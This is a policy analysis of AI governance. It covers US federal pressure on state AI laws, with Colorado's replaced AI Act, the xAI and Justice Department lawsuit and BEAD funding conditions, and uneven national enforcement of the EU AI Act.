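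Congress can strengthen federal oversight without setting a floor that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act of July combined new federal powers with a ceiling, and a future Congress could do the same. Alarm about what models can do, including the hacking abilities that moved Trahan, helps explain why lawmakers want more oversight, but not why they stopped trying to override stricter state laws. The criticism Trahan faced at home and the November election results are more likely reasons for that.

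Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The bills will also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. President Trump asked Congress for a law that removes burdensome state rules, but a bill that only sets minimum standards would add federal rules and leave the strictest state ones in place.

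## Federal pressure on states without a new statute

State AI laws can change under federal pressure even if Congress does not override them and no court strikes them down. Since December 2025 the Trump administration has joined a lawsuit against one state, threatened to withhold money from others and lobbied state legislators. A lawsuit can have an effect long before a judge rules, because companies do not know whether to prepare for the law and the state must pay to defend it. A threat to withhold money works as long as legislators believe it. Lobbying costs the least, but its effects are the hardest to measure because much of it happens in private.

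### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

Colorado passed SB 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. It was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in, "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination (Cooper, Weaver et al., *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026).

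The term included discriminatory effects as well as deliberate unequal treatment. For example, a hiring program that is not given an applicant's sex but marks down anyone with a gap in employment may reject more women than men, because women more often stop work to raise children. Even if the developer never intended this, it could have broken the law by not taking reasonable care to prevent it.

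Developers also had to disclose how they had trained a system and what discrimination its intended uses might cause. Deployers had to run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and tell people when it was involved in a decision about them.

Two Democratic officials responsible for the law, Governor Jared Polis and Attorney General Phil Weiser, had doubts about it from early on and warned that separate state rules would make it harder to build a strong technology sector. Many in the industry feared that companies would avoid doing business in Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* (2026). Legislators tried to amend the act but could agree only to postpone it, eventually to 30 June 2026.

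### xAI and the Justice Department sue

Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the act. It argued that the act violated free speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause. xAI had already sued California in December over a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. A trial court refused to suspend that law, and xAI appealed.

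On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it was asking to join the Colorado case. It relied only on the Equal Protection Clause, with two arguments:

- **The act compels discrimination.** A company that is liable for unequal results will adjust its system's outputs by race, sex or religion to avoid them, so the state is in effect forcing it to discriminate.
- **The act authorises discrimination.** It exempted systems whose only purpose is to widen a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The department said that this let companies discriminate on purpose.

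The first argument depends on whether companies have any other way to comply. The developer of the hiring program could stop penalising anyone for employment gaps, which would treat men and women alike. The act also required reasonable care rather than a guarantee of equal results. The department's case would be stronger for a system in which every useful predictor was closely tied to race or sex, because the developer might have to choose between accuracy and equal results.

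The second argument has a different weakness, because exempting a practice from one statute does not make it lawful under other laws against discrimination. But the exemption did favour a particular purpose, and the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious university admissions suggests that federal judges might have been sceptical of it.

It is unclear whether the Colorado case is the task force's first under the December order. The Justice Department memo that created the task force lists interference with interstate commerce as a ground for suing, but the complaint against Colorado did not mention effects on other states, and the department's announcement did not mention the task force. The complaint does cite the order's policy, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. The argument may be narrow because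 federal civil rights law specifically lets the attorney general join private lawsuits about equal protection.

After the department stepped in, xAI agreed not to ask for an injunction until Weiser had written the rules for applying the act, and Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court had decided on that request. The agreement did not cover other companies, so Cooper and colleagues advised them to keep following the case. Weiser later confirmed that he would not enforce the original law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape* (2026). The federal side thus got a pause in enforcement without winning a court ruling.

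In this dispute, developers nearly received contradictory signals. Colorado wanted them to prevent unequal results, and the Justice Department said that this would make them discriminate illegally. Colorado's requirement never took effect, so no developer had to choose between the two positions.

### A law based on notice

Colorado legislators introduced a replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, a week after the Justice Department's announcement. It passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act therefore never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027.

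The table compares the main duties under the old act, as described by Cooper and colleagues, with those under the new one, as described in the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty, but existing discrimination law still applies |
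| Information from developers | How they trained the system and what discrimination might result | Intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and instructions for human review |
| Deployers' internal controls | Risk-management programme and impact assessments | Records of compliance, kept for at least three years |
| Notice to the public | Tell people when a system is involved in a decision | Tell people at the point of contact, and explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision |

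An employer in Denver that uses the hiring program would have to tell applicants about it and, if its ranking contributed to a rejection, explain this in plain language. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires that this person have the authority to overturn the decision and not simply defer to the program. But the employer only has to offer this review "to the extent commercially reasonable", which a company with thousands of applicants may read narrowly.

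Under the new law, neither the employer nor the developer has to check in advance whether the program disadvantages women. Discovering discrimination therefore falls more to applicants, but a woman who learns that the program ranked her low cannot tell from her own case whether it ranks women low in general.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. People can still sue under older discrimination law, in which case courts will divide fault between the developer and the deployer. A developer cannot use a contract to escape liability under the state's main discrimination statute for its own conduct, according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

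The Federal Trade Commission objected to this liability in its July proposal. Sequeira (2026) notes in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the proposal also singled out the law Colorado had already repealed. Federal pressure on the state therefore continued after it replaced the act.

Weiser's office published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). The rules matter because the law applies only to systems that "materially influence" a decision. A company whose recruiters read every application might argue that its program's ranking was only a minor factor. In its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law asked the public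 how to distinguish material influence from trivial influence.

### What the lawsuit changed

The timing makes the federal lawsuit look decisive. After failing for two years to agree on a new version of the act, legislators introduced and passed one within three weeks of the Justice Department's intervention. The new law also dropped the duty the department had challenged.

But much of the work predated the lawsuit. A task force convened by the governor had been meeting for about six months, and the bill adopted many of its recommendations, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). An earlier bill in the Colorado General Assembly would have replaced the 2024 act with disclosure duties, starting in February 2026. Legislators also faced a deadline, because the 2024 act was due to take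 effect on 30 June.

The new bill had unusually broad support. At a hearing on 5 May, both the state branch of the American Civil Liberties Union and the Colorado Technology Association spoke in favour of it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB26-189* (2026). The state Chamber of Commerce, a communications workers' union and Consumer Reports asked for amendments.

The lawsuit may still have affected the bargaining. Before it, consumer groups could refuse a weak compromise and let the 2024 act take effect. Once Weiser had agreed not to enforce the act against xAI, that option was less useful to them. But if the task force's drafts from before 9 April already left out the duty of reasonable care, the lawsuit changed the law's content very little. On the available evidence, the federal government probably hastened a retreat that Colorado's governor and technology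 industry already wanted.

Minnesota, by contrast, defended its law when xAI sued in July over the state's ban on "nudification" technology, which generates realistic nude images of people from ordinary photos. Companies face a penalty of $500,000 for each violation of the ban, which took effect on 1 August. A federal judge refused to suspend it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law's signing to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). xAI appealed. The ruling does little to resolve the free-speech question, but the case shows that a state can defend its law in court instead of changing it. Minnesota also had an easier opponent, since AI Challenge Watch lists the case as a private challenge.

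### Conditions on broadband money

The administration's largest financial threat involves the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which is meant to bring fast internet to places that lack it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs the programme and distributes the money through the states.

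In 2025 the administration changed BEAD's rules to make construction cheaper. This left more than $20 billion that states did not need for building networks, according to POTs and PANs' *New BEAD*, a post on a broadband consultant's blog. Officials call this "non-deployment" money. States had planned to use some of it to help people get online, but the administration withdrew its approval for such projects in the summer of 2025, as Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) reported.

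The president's December order threatened states' non-deployment money but not their construction money. It told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the non-deployment money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", as quoted in POTs and PANs' *BEAD Non-deployment Complications*. It also told other agencies to see whether they could attach similar conditions to their own discretionary grants. According to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*, a state might have to promise not to enforce an existing AI law while it received a grant.

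Conditions like these have legal limits. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold part of the highway money from states with a drinking age below 21, but required such conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the programme. Congress never put an AI condition into BEAD, although Senate Republicans tried to add one in June 2025 as part of the moratorium that the Senate later removed. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned that their text could put all $42.45 billion at risk, but the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, disputed this (Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*).

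The December order seems written to address the problem of relatedness in advance. It directed the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that depend on them. States could reply that a law on hiring software has very little to do with laying cable.

No state is known to have lost BEAD money because of an AI law. The Commerce Department missed the March deadline for its list of onerous state laws and still had not published it by late April, according to Cooper and colleagues. Without a list, no state could become ineligible in the way the order describes. The administration instead kept every state waiting:

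- In February, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified that the non-deployment money would still go to the states, according to Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026).
- On 6 March, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, postponed guidance on how states could use it. She said the agency needed more time to review comments, Community Networks' *BEAD ‘Non-Deployment’ Fund Guidance A No Show, Creating More Delays* reported.
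- In June, Roth promised the guidance for "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026).
- In September, NTIA put some of the remaining $21 billion towards a new round of construction but said that further guidance was not coming right away, as Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*.
- At the end of that month, six senators from both parties were still asking for the guidance, according to Keith (2026), in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*.

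A state without any AI law therefore waited as long as California did. California accepted $1.4 billion in construction money in November, even though it has a law on frontier AI models. The conditions it disputed concerned telecommunications, including its net neutrality law, which stops internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. Neenan (2026) reports in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that consumer advocates had urged the state to refuse the money, fearing the conditions would in effect nullify that law. BEAD has thus put pressure on state law, but so far on telecommunications rather than AI.

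The threat could still influence legislators who had not yet voted on a bill. In Missouri, a broad bill on AI liability met resistance because opponents said the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband funding, according to *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. There is no sign that the federal government withheld any of that money over the bill.

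The missing list may even have helped the bill's opponents. Missouri's legislators had no published list of laws to compare their bill with, so they could not rule out that passing it would cost the state its money. Blair Levin, an analyst at New Street Research, told Fierce Network (2025) that some states might decide not to fight, to get their money sooner. He also expected both Republican and Democratic states to press Washington over how it defined "onerous". However, such a threat weakens over time, since a state that gives way and still receives nothing has little reason to give way again.

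### Lobbying in Republican states

Tennessee is the clearest case of lobbying. On 24 March 2026 Ken Yager, a Republican state senator, presented a bill to regulate frontier models and companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. He told a committee about families that these chatbots had harmed. Two weeks later, before another committee, he supported an amendment that removed the rules on frontier models. MultiState attributes the change to White House intervention.

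The sponsor's conduct supports that explanation. He changed position within two weeks and gave up only the part of the bill that the administration opposed. If Tennessee's legislators had merely disliked regulating AI, they would probably have weakened the chatbot rules too.

The evidence from other states is weaker. MultiState reports that frontier-model bills in Utah, Florida and Nebraska stalled or changed after federal pressure. Most bills fail, often for routine reasons such as a crowded calendar, so a stalled bill is weak evidence of outside influence. An amendment that removes exactly what the White House objected to would be stronger evidence.

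Republicans hold the majority in all of these legislatures, as they do in Missouri. A Republican legislator may want the president's support at the next election, or at least to avoid his criticism. Democrats in Illinois or California have much less to lose from a quarrel with him and might even gain from one.

### States that went ahead

Six months after the president's order, legislators had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in the previous year, including some from Republicans, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in a report published by ABC News as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). All 50 states had AI bills in 2025, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

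The Associated Press found no indication that the White House had carried out its threats to sue a state over an AI law or withhold money. However, the Justice Department had joined xAI's case in April, so the finding about lawsuits holds only for those the federal government started itself.

Illinois went furthest on safety. Its legislature almost unanimously approved a bill that requires the largest developers to plan against catastrophes and have an independent auditor check whether they follow their plans. The sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the president's threat, saying "we're pretty independent". The vote suggests that party alone does not explain how legislators responded, since many Republicans in Illinois voted for the kind of rule that Republicans in Tennessee dropped. The Illinois Republicans were in the minority, though, and could not have stopped the bill.

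Counting bills can hide the effects of federal pressure. Yager's bill counts as one AI bill introduced in 2026 whether or not it still covers frontier models. Counting laws passed has the same problem. Colorado added two AI laws in 2026, but one replaced a stricter law. To measure the pressure, researchers would have to compare the text of each bill before and after federal officials objected to it.

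### Which rules gave way

Federal pressure worked best on rules that had not yet taken effect. A sponsor can quickly remove part of a bill, but repealing a law takes a majority in both chambers and usually the governor's signature. Colorado's act had passed, but no company yet had to comply with it and no resident had used the rights it granted. No state in these cases repealed an AI law that was already in force. California's training-data law survived xAI's first attempt to suspend it, as Minnesota's ban did.

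Political support within the state also mattered. Colorado's governor and attorney general had criticised their state's act long before the Justice Department did, while almost nobody in the Illinois legislature opposed the frontier bill. A law's strictness seems to matter less. Minnesota's ban carries very high penalties and is still in force, while Tennessee dropped rules of a type that California, New York and Illinois adopted.

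These explanations overlap too much to separate with so few cases. The frontier-model bills that failed were all still pending in Republican states, so either their early stage or their sponsors' politics could explain the failures. A better test would be a Republican state that already enforces a frontier-model law and comes under pressure to repeal it.

The subject of a rule makes a clearer difference. The December order included a promise to leave child protection alone, and MultiState found that legislators were turning to companion chatbots as a safer subject. Colorado passed a chatbot law in the same session that it replaced its AI Act. From January 2027, companies that offer chatbots there must estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to a machine and have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide.

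Legislators who want rules for frontier models therefore have a reason to combine them with child-protection rules. Yager did this in Tennessee and described the whole bill as child protection, but the White House still objected to the frontier rules.

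## One EU law, enforced by 27 member states

The EU has largely settled who may write the rules for AI, while American governments are still fighting over it. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, and its first recital says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them to. But the Act leaves most enforcement to 27 national administrations, so a company that breaks the same rule in two countries may be investigated in only one.

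In *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations*, Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills since 2021 and found that more than half apply the AI Act. Schrepel concludes that differences in enforcement now test the EU's single market more than differences in national rules do.

### What member states may decide

| Article of the AI Act | What it leaves to a member state |
|---|---|
| 2(3) | AI for national security, which the Act does not cover |
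| 2(11) | Laws that protect workers better when employers use AI |
| 5(5) | Whether its police may use live face recognition within the Act's limits, or under stricter ones |
| 26(10) | Stricter limits on searching recorded images for faces |
| 70 | Which bodies enforce the Act, and how many |
| 99 | The scale of fines below the Act's maximums, and whether to fine public bodies at all |

Articles 70 and 99 probably matter most to companies. The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Two countries could stay below that maximum and still punish the same conduct very differently.

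National market surveillance authorities check AI systems once they are on sale. They can demand a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose fines. Any person or company with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. A separate notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test some high-risk systems before sale.

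Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission, which supervises them, could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

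The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a figure of about 40 for the AI Office's safety unit that autumn. The Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and reportedly plans formal investigations of both, so a large share of that staff may soon be busy with two companies.

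### The missing authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and choose one as a single point of contact. In March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27 states. Three were provisional because the national decisions had not yet been finally adopted.

The list makes the delay look somewhat worse than it was. Finland, Hungary and Malta had named authorities but did not appear on it, perhaps because the Commission was still considering their notifications. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, made the latest full count on 17 June 2026:

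- Nine states had named both kinds of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia.
- Twelve had a bill, an announcement or only one of the two authorities. They included France, Germany, Poland and Spain.
- Six had named neither: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece.

Germany's law took effect six weeks later, which would bring the total to ten. Poland's lower house had also passed a bill by June, but the upper house had not yet voted on it.

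*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a much higher count and maintains that every member state met the deadline. It relies on lists of the bodies that already enforce product safety rules, from toys to lifts, and these bodies will deal with AI inside such products. But the lists don't show people where to complain about a chatbot, and the Commission's own list had no entry for most countries.

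The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to name an authority, after sending a letter of formal notice and then a reasoned opinion. No such case over the AI Act has come to light, but the Commission has opened cases over other laws. Agence Europe reported letters to 18 member states that had not appointed a body to implement the Data Governance Act, in place since September 2023. In November 2026 the Commission wrote to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland because they had not named all the authorities required by a law against deforestation, according to EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026). Their deadline had passed almost three years earlier. At that pace, the first letters over the AI Act would go out in the middle of 2028.

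A missing authority is a weak signal that companies can ignore the Act. People harmed by a banned system may still be able to sue, and data protection authorities can act against some of the same conduct. A company that builds its product around the lack of enforcement also risks an authority being appointed later. But the overall risk looks fairly low for a small breach that harms nobody enough to justify a lawsuit.

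### One complaint in four countries

Since 2 August 2026, the Act has required a bank's chatbot to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. If it does not, what a customer can do about it depends on the country.

*EU AI Act in Ireland* (Pollock, 2025) describes how Ireland spread enforcement across 15 existing bodies, including the Central Bank and the consumer protection commission. The customer could presumably go to the Central Bank, which already supervises the bank. Anyone unsure which body to choose could ask the Minister for Enterprise, the contact point until a new National AI Office, due by August 2026, takes over. This design benefits a medical device maker, which can deal with a health regulator that knows its products, but a company whose software serves banks, schools and hospitals may have to deal with several regulators.

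Italy's national AI law, in force since 10 October 2025, puts the country's cybersecurity agency in charge of market surveillance, while a second government agency is the notifying authority. Financial regulators, including the Bank of Italy, still supervise their own sectors, so the customer would probably end up at a central bank there too. The law also requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, and makes spreading harmful deepfakes a crime punishable by one to five years in prison. An Italian whose face appears in such a video can therefore go to the police, regardless of what the cybersecurity agency does.

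Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July 2026, almost a year late. Parliament had taken up the bill on 11 June (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, became the main supervisor and the central office for complaints, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*. A single office makes complaining simpler for customers than in Ireland. The Act has banned employers from using software to read workers' emotions since February 2025, but six months before the German law took effect, a worker in Germany subjected to this had no AI authority to complain to.

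Denmark's first AI law took effect on the day of the deadline. But when the disclosure rules began to apply, the responsible ministry said it was still working on naming the authorities to supervise them, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill to name those authorities had lapsed because of the March election. The first law probably covered only the parts of the Act that applied in 2025, so the nine "clear" countries in the June count may have gaps too.

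The Danish customer therefore had no real way to complain. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said the same of people who come across an unlabelled deepfake. Companies were also unhappy. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the Confederation of Danish Industry said that firms could not put off compliance until the next parliamentary year and needed authorities that could guide them. Without such authorities, firms had to guess what the rules required and faced no enforcement if they broke them.

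### The omnibus and the new dates

Several governments wanted more time. Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in June 2025, and Poland was open to one. On 18 November France and Germany jointly asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI the next day.

The main argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards turn general duties, such as keeping a system accurate, into tests that a company can run. A company that follows the standards can presume that it complies. Without them, a company would have had to work out for itself what accuracy meant for a program that sorts job applications. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, or by a set date at the latest. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which let companies plan, but the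 rules may start before the standards are ready.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First eight banned practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement against general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on apps that make sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
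| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. This duty has also been delayed and now starts on 2 December 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

Sweden, Poland, France and Germany were also still among the twelve half-ready countries in the June count. The postponement spared them embarrassment, because the most demanding rules would otherwise have started in August 2026 with nobody to enforce them in much of the EU. The concern about standards was real too, and both problems were reasons for delay.

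The omnibus changed the law for everyone, so it is not a contradictory signal, but companies did receive conflicting signals in the months before it was adopted. From November 2025, the Commission and two of the largest member states were saying that August was too soon for companies to be ready, while the Act still required it. Firms could keep preparing and risk spending money early, or stop and risk breaking the law if the negotiations failed. The final text arrived in July, weeks before the old deadline.

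### Face recognition in Hungary

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned gatherings that break a 2021 law against showing homosexuality to minors, which in effect banned the Budapest Pride march. People who attended risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Parliament also allowed the police to use face recognition for all minor offences, including attending a banned gathering.

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, and attending a march is not among the exceptions. Police may use it only to look for missing people and the victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes that carry at least four years in prison.

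Whether Hungary broke the ban depends on what counts as real-time identification. Its police send pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. Hungary can argue that this is a search of recorded images. Critics answer that a match within minutes intimidates a crowd just as much as an instant one. The Act's definition of real-time also includes short delays, so that police cannot evade the ban by waiting briefly. If the search does not count as real-time, the system is high-risk under the Act. The police would then need approval from a judge or an independent authority in most cases, but only from December 2027, because the omnibus postponed those rules too.

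Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared Pride a municipal event that needed no police permission, and well over 100,000 people are thought to have marched on 28 June 2025. The city had invited them to do what the national police had forbidden. These contradictory signals concerned the march itself. The conflict over face recognition was between Hungarian and EU law, and the police had to choose which to follow.

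No EU court is known to have ruled on whether the face-recognition law complies with the AI Act, though the Commission said it was examining the law. In July 2025 the police said they would not act against the marchers, so no marcher had a fine to challenge in court. In January 2026 prosecutors charged the mayor with organising a banned gathering and asked for a fine.

Nobody in Hungary had the job of enforcing Article 5 on the day of the march, because the deadline for naming authorities was still five weeks away. Hungary later made its Minister for Enterprise Development the market surveillance authority, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Act requires these authorities to be independent, but a minister is badly placed to tell his own government's police to stop using a system. Under the Act, only data protection authorities or bodies with similar safeguards may supervise high-risk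 police systems.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy went the other way, restricting products that other EU countries allowed. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that the company had no legal basis for training ChatGPT on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users and reopened it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and a question about age. The authority fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI challenged the fine, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026.

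The Italian authority issued its order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on 30 January 2025, after the companies behind the chatbot told it that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. No decision lifting the order has come to light. Italy was less isolated this time, because Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to remove the app from their German stores.

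Both orders applied an EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has protected personal data across the EU since May 2018. Neither contradicted an EU decision, because no EU body had approved the products. Companies nevertheless received a different signal in Italy than elsewhere. OpenAI took weeks to make the changes that let it reopen there. The fine took another 20 months, and a court later overturned it.

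Italy could act alone because neither company had a main office in the EU. Under the GDPR, a company that has one deals mainly with that country's authority. OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users in February 2024, so Italy could now block ChatGPT alone only in urgent cases and for at most three months. A national authority would also find it hard to use the AI Act to repeat the 2023 order, because the omnibus gave the AI Office sole charge of chatbots like ChatGPT.

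### What happened to data protection in Ireland

Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the GDPR makes the Irish Data Protection Commission their lead authority. It investigates and drafts a decision, and the other countries' authorities can object to it. If they cannot agree, a board of all the national authorities votes to settle the dispute, and the Irish commission must follow the result.

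The cases moved slowly at first. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a rights group, calculated that 98 percent of the major cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Complaints filed against Facebook and Instagram on the day the regulation took effect did not lead to fines until January 2023. The fines totaled €390 million.

Ireland's draft decisions were also milder than other countries wanted. It proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the fine rose to €225 million after the board intervened. In a case about sending Europeans' data to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine, but the board made it impose one, which came to €1.2 billion. By 2023, according to the same rights group, the board had overruled three quarters of Ireland's decisions in major EU-wide cases.

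Ireland later imposed most of Europe's GDPR fines by value, with €3.5 billion of the about €5.9 billion that the law firm DLA Piper had counted by January 2025. This total is poor evidence that a lead authority does well when left alone, because other countries were responsible for much of the size of several of the largest fines. In the Irish commission's defence, hard cases take time and companies challenge large fines in court.

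The AI Act differs from the GDPR in ways that should prevent the same bottleneck. The largest model developers answer to the Commission, wherever they have their headquarters. For other systems there is no lead authority, and any country can act against a product on its own market. The Act then spreads the result:

1. A national authority finds that a system breaks the Act and orders the company to correct or withdraw it.
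2. If the company does not, the authority restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
3. They have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a banned practice. If nobody objects, all member states must restrict the system.
4. If anyone does object, the Commission consults the country and the company and decides whether the measure was justified.

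One active authority could therefore get a product removed from the market in all 27 countries, even if several of the others have barely begun operating. The Commission's power to make the final decision also protects companies from an authority that reads the Act too strictly.

The AI Act is weaker in another respect. Its procedure starts only when an authority takes a measure, and it includes no vote like the one that forced Ireland to raise its fines. Marcelin explains that the European AI Board, where the member states meet, only advises and coordinates. If a Hungarian police force misuses a system that exists only in Hungary, no other country's authority has that system on its own market to act against. The Commission can sue Hungary, but that is the same slow route as when a country has not appointed an authority.

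### Why countries might want different enforcers

The case for national variation starts from the fact that AI is part of almost every industry. CMS argues that regulating banks now requires regulating the AI they use, so a central bank should do both. The same holds for medicines agencies and medical software. A single AI regulator would have to learn medicine, lending and lift safety, or keep consulting the regulators that already know these fields.

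Countries also differ in the regulators and specialist staff they already have. Cyprus gave every role to its Commissioner of Communications, which suits a small administration with few specialists. Finland divided supervision among existing bodies such as its energy and medicines authorities. Poland's bill would create a new commission on the development and safety of AI. If the EU had imposed one design, it would have wasted expertise in some countries and required staff that others do not have.

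Many countries have chosen a regulator that is only partly suited to the work. The consultancy Cullen International surveyed 19 European countries in April 2026 and found nine that had given enforcement tasks to their telecoms regulators. These regulators understand networks and technical standards, but the high-risk rules mostly concern hiring, credit, schools and policing, where the hard part is often recognising discrimination.

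Variation also causes problems for companies. CMS expects some 2,000 authorities to interpret the same text differently, at least in the first years, and considers their power to inspect source code excessive. In theory, a Greek recycling agency could ask for the code of a high-risk system in its field. Few such agencies will have anyone who can read it, so a company is more likely to suffer from two regulators disagreeing about whether its product is high-risk.

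Expertise and tradition are good reasons for Ireland to have 15 authorities and Cyprus one. They can also excuse some delay, since dividing work among ten Dutch regulators takes longer than giving it all to one. But a Danish bank customer with a complaint still has nowhere to send it.

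## Whether contradictory signals speed up or slow down risky deployment

Contradictory signals could plausibly make companies rush or hold back. A Danish bank that does not know who will supervise its chatbot can launch it anyway or wait until someone can answer its questions. A company has a similar choice when a Chinese district offers it a subsidy and Beijing issues a warning.

### Two opposed arguments

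The first argument assumes that one authority pays for adoption while another issues a warning it does not enforce:

1. The subsidy is worth a known sum, and the company receives it soon.
2. The warning carries no penalty, so ignoring it costs nothing for now.
3. The subsidy therefore attracts companies that would not otherwise have adopted the product, including some without the staff to run it safely.
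4. Precautions cost money, and the subsidy does not depend on them.
5. More companies adopt early, and many of them are careless.

The second step is the weakest, because officials who issue a warning may later issue a ban. A company that remembers Alibaba's cancelled chip orders will allow for that risk. The fourth step depends on the terms of the grant. It holds for Longgang's draft subsidies for OpenClaw but not for Wuxi's, which came with security conditions.

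The opposite argument starts from the company's uncertainty:

1. The company cannot tell which authority will prevail.
2. A ban would destroy most of what it had spent.
3. Waiting is cheap, because the product will still be on sale next year.
4. If the company does not want to wait, it can build one version that satisfies the strictest authority, which often costs less than building several.
5. Companies therefore wait, or follow the strictest rule everywhere.

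This describes a bank better than a startup, because a startup that waits may lose its market to a rival. The fourth step also works only if the authorities disagree about how strict to be. If a city wants a product on its streets and a ministry wants to ban it there, no version of the product can satisfy both.

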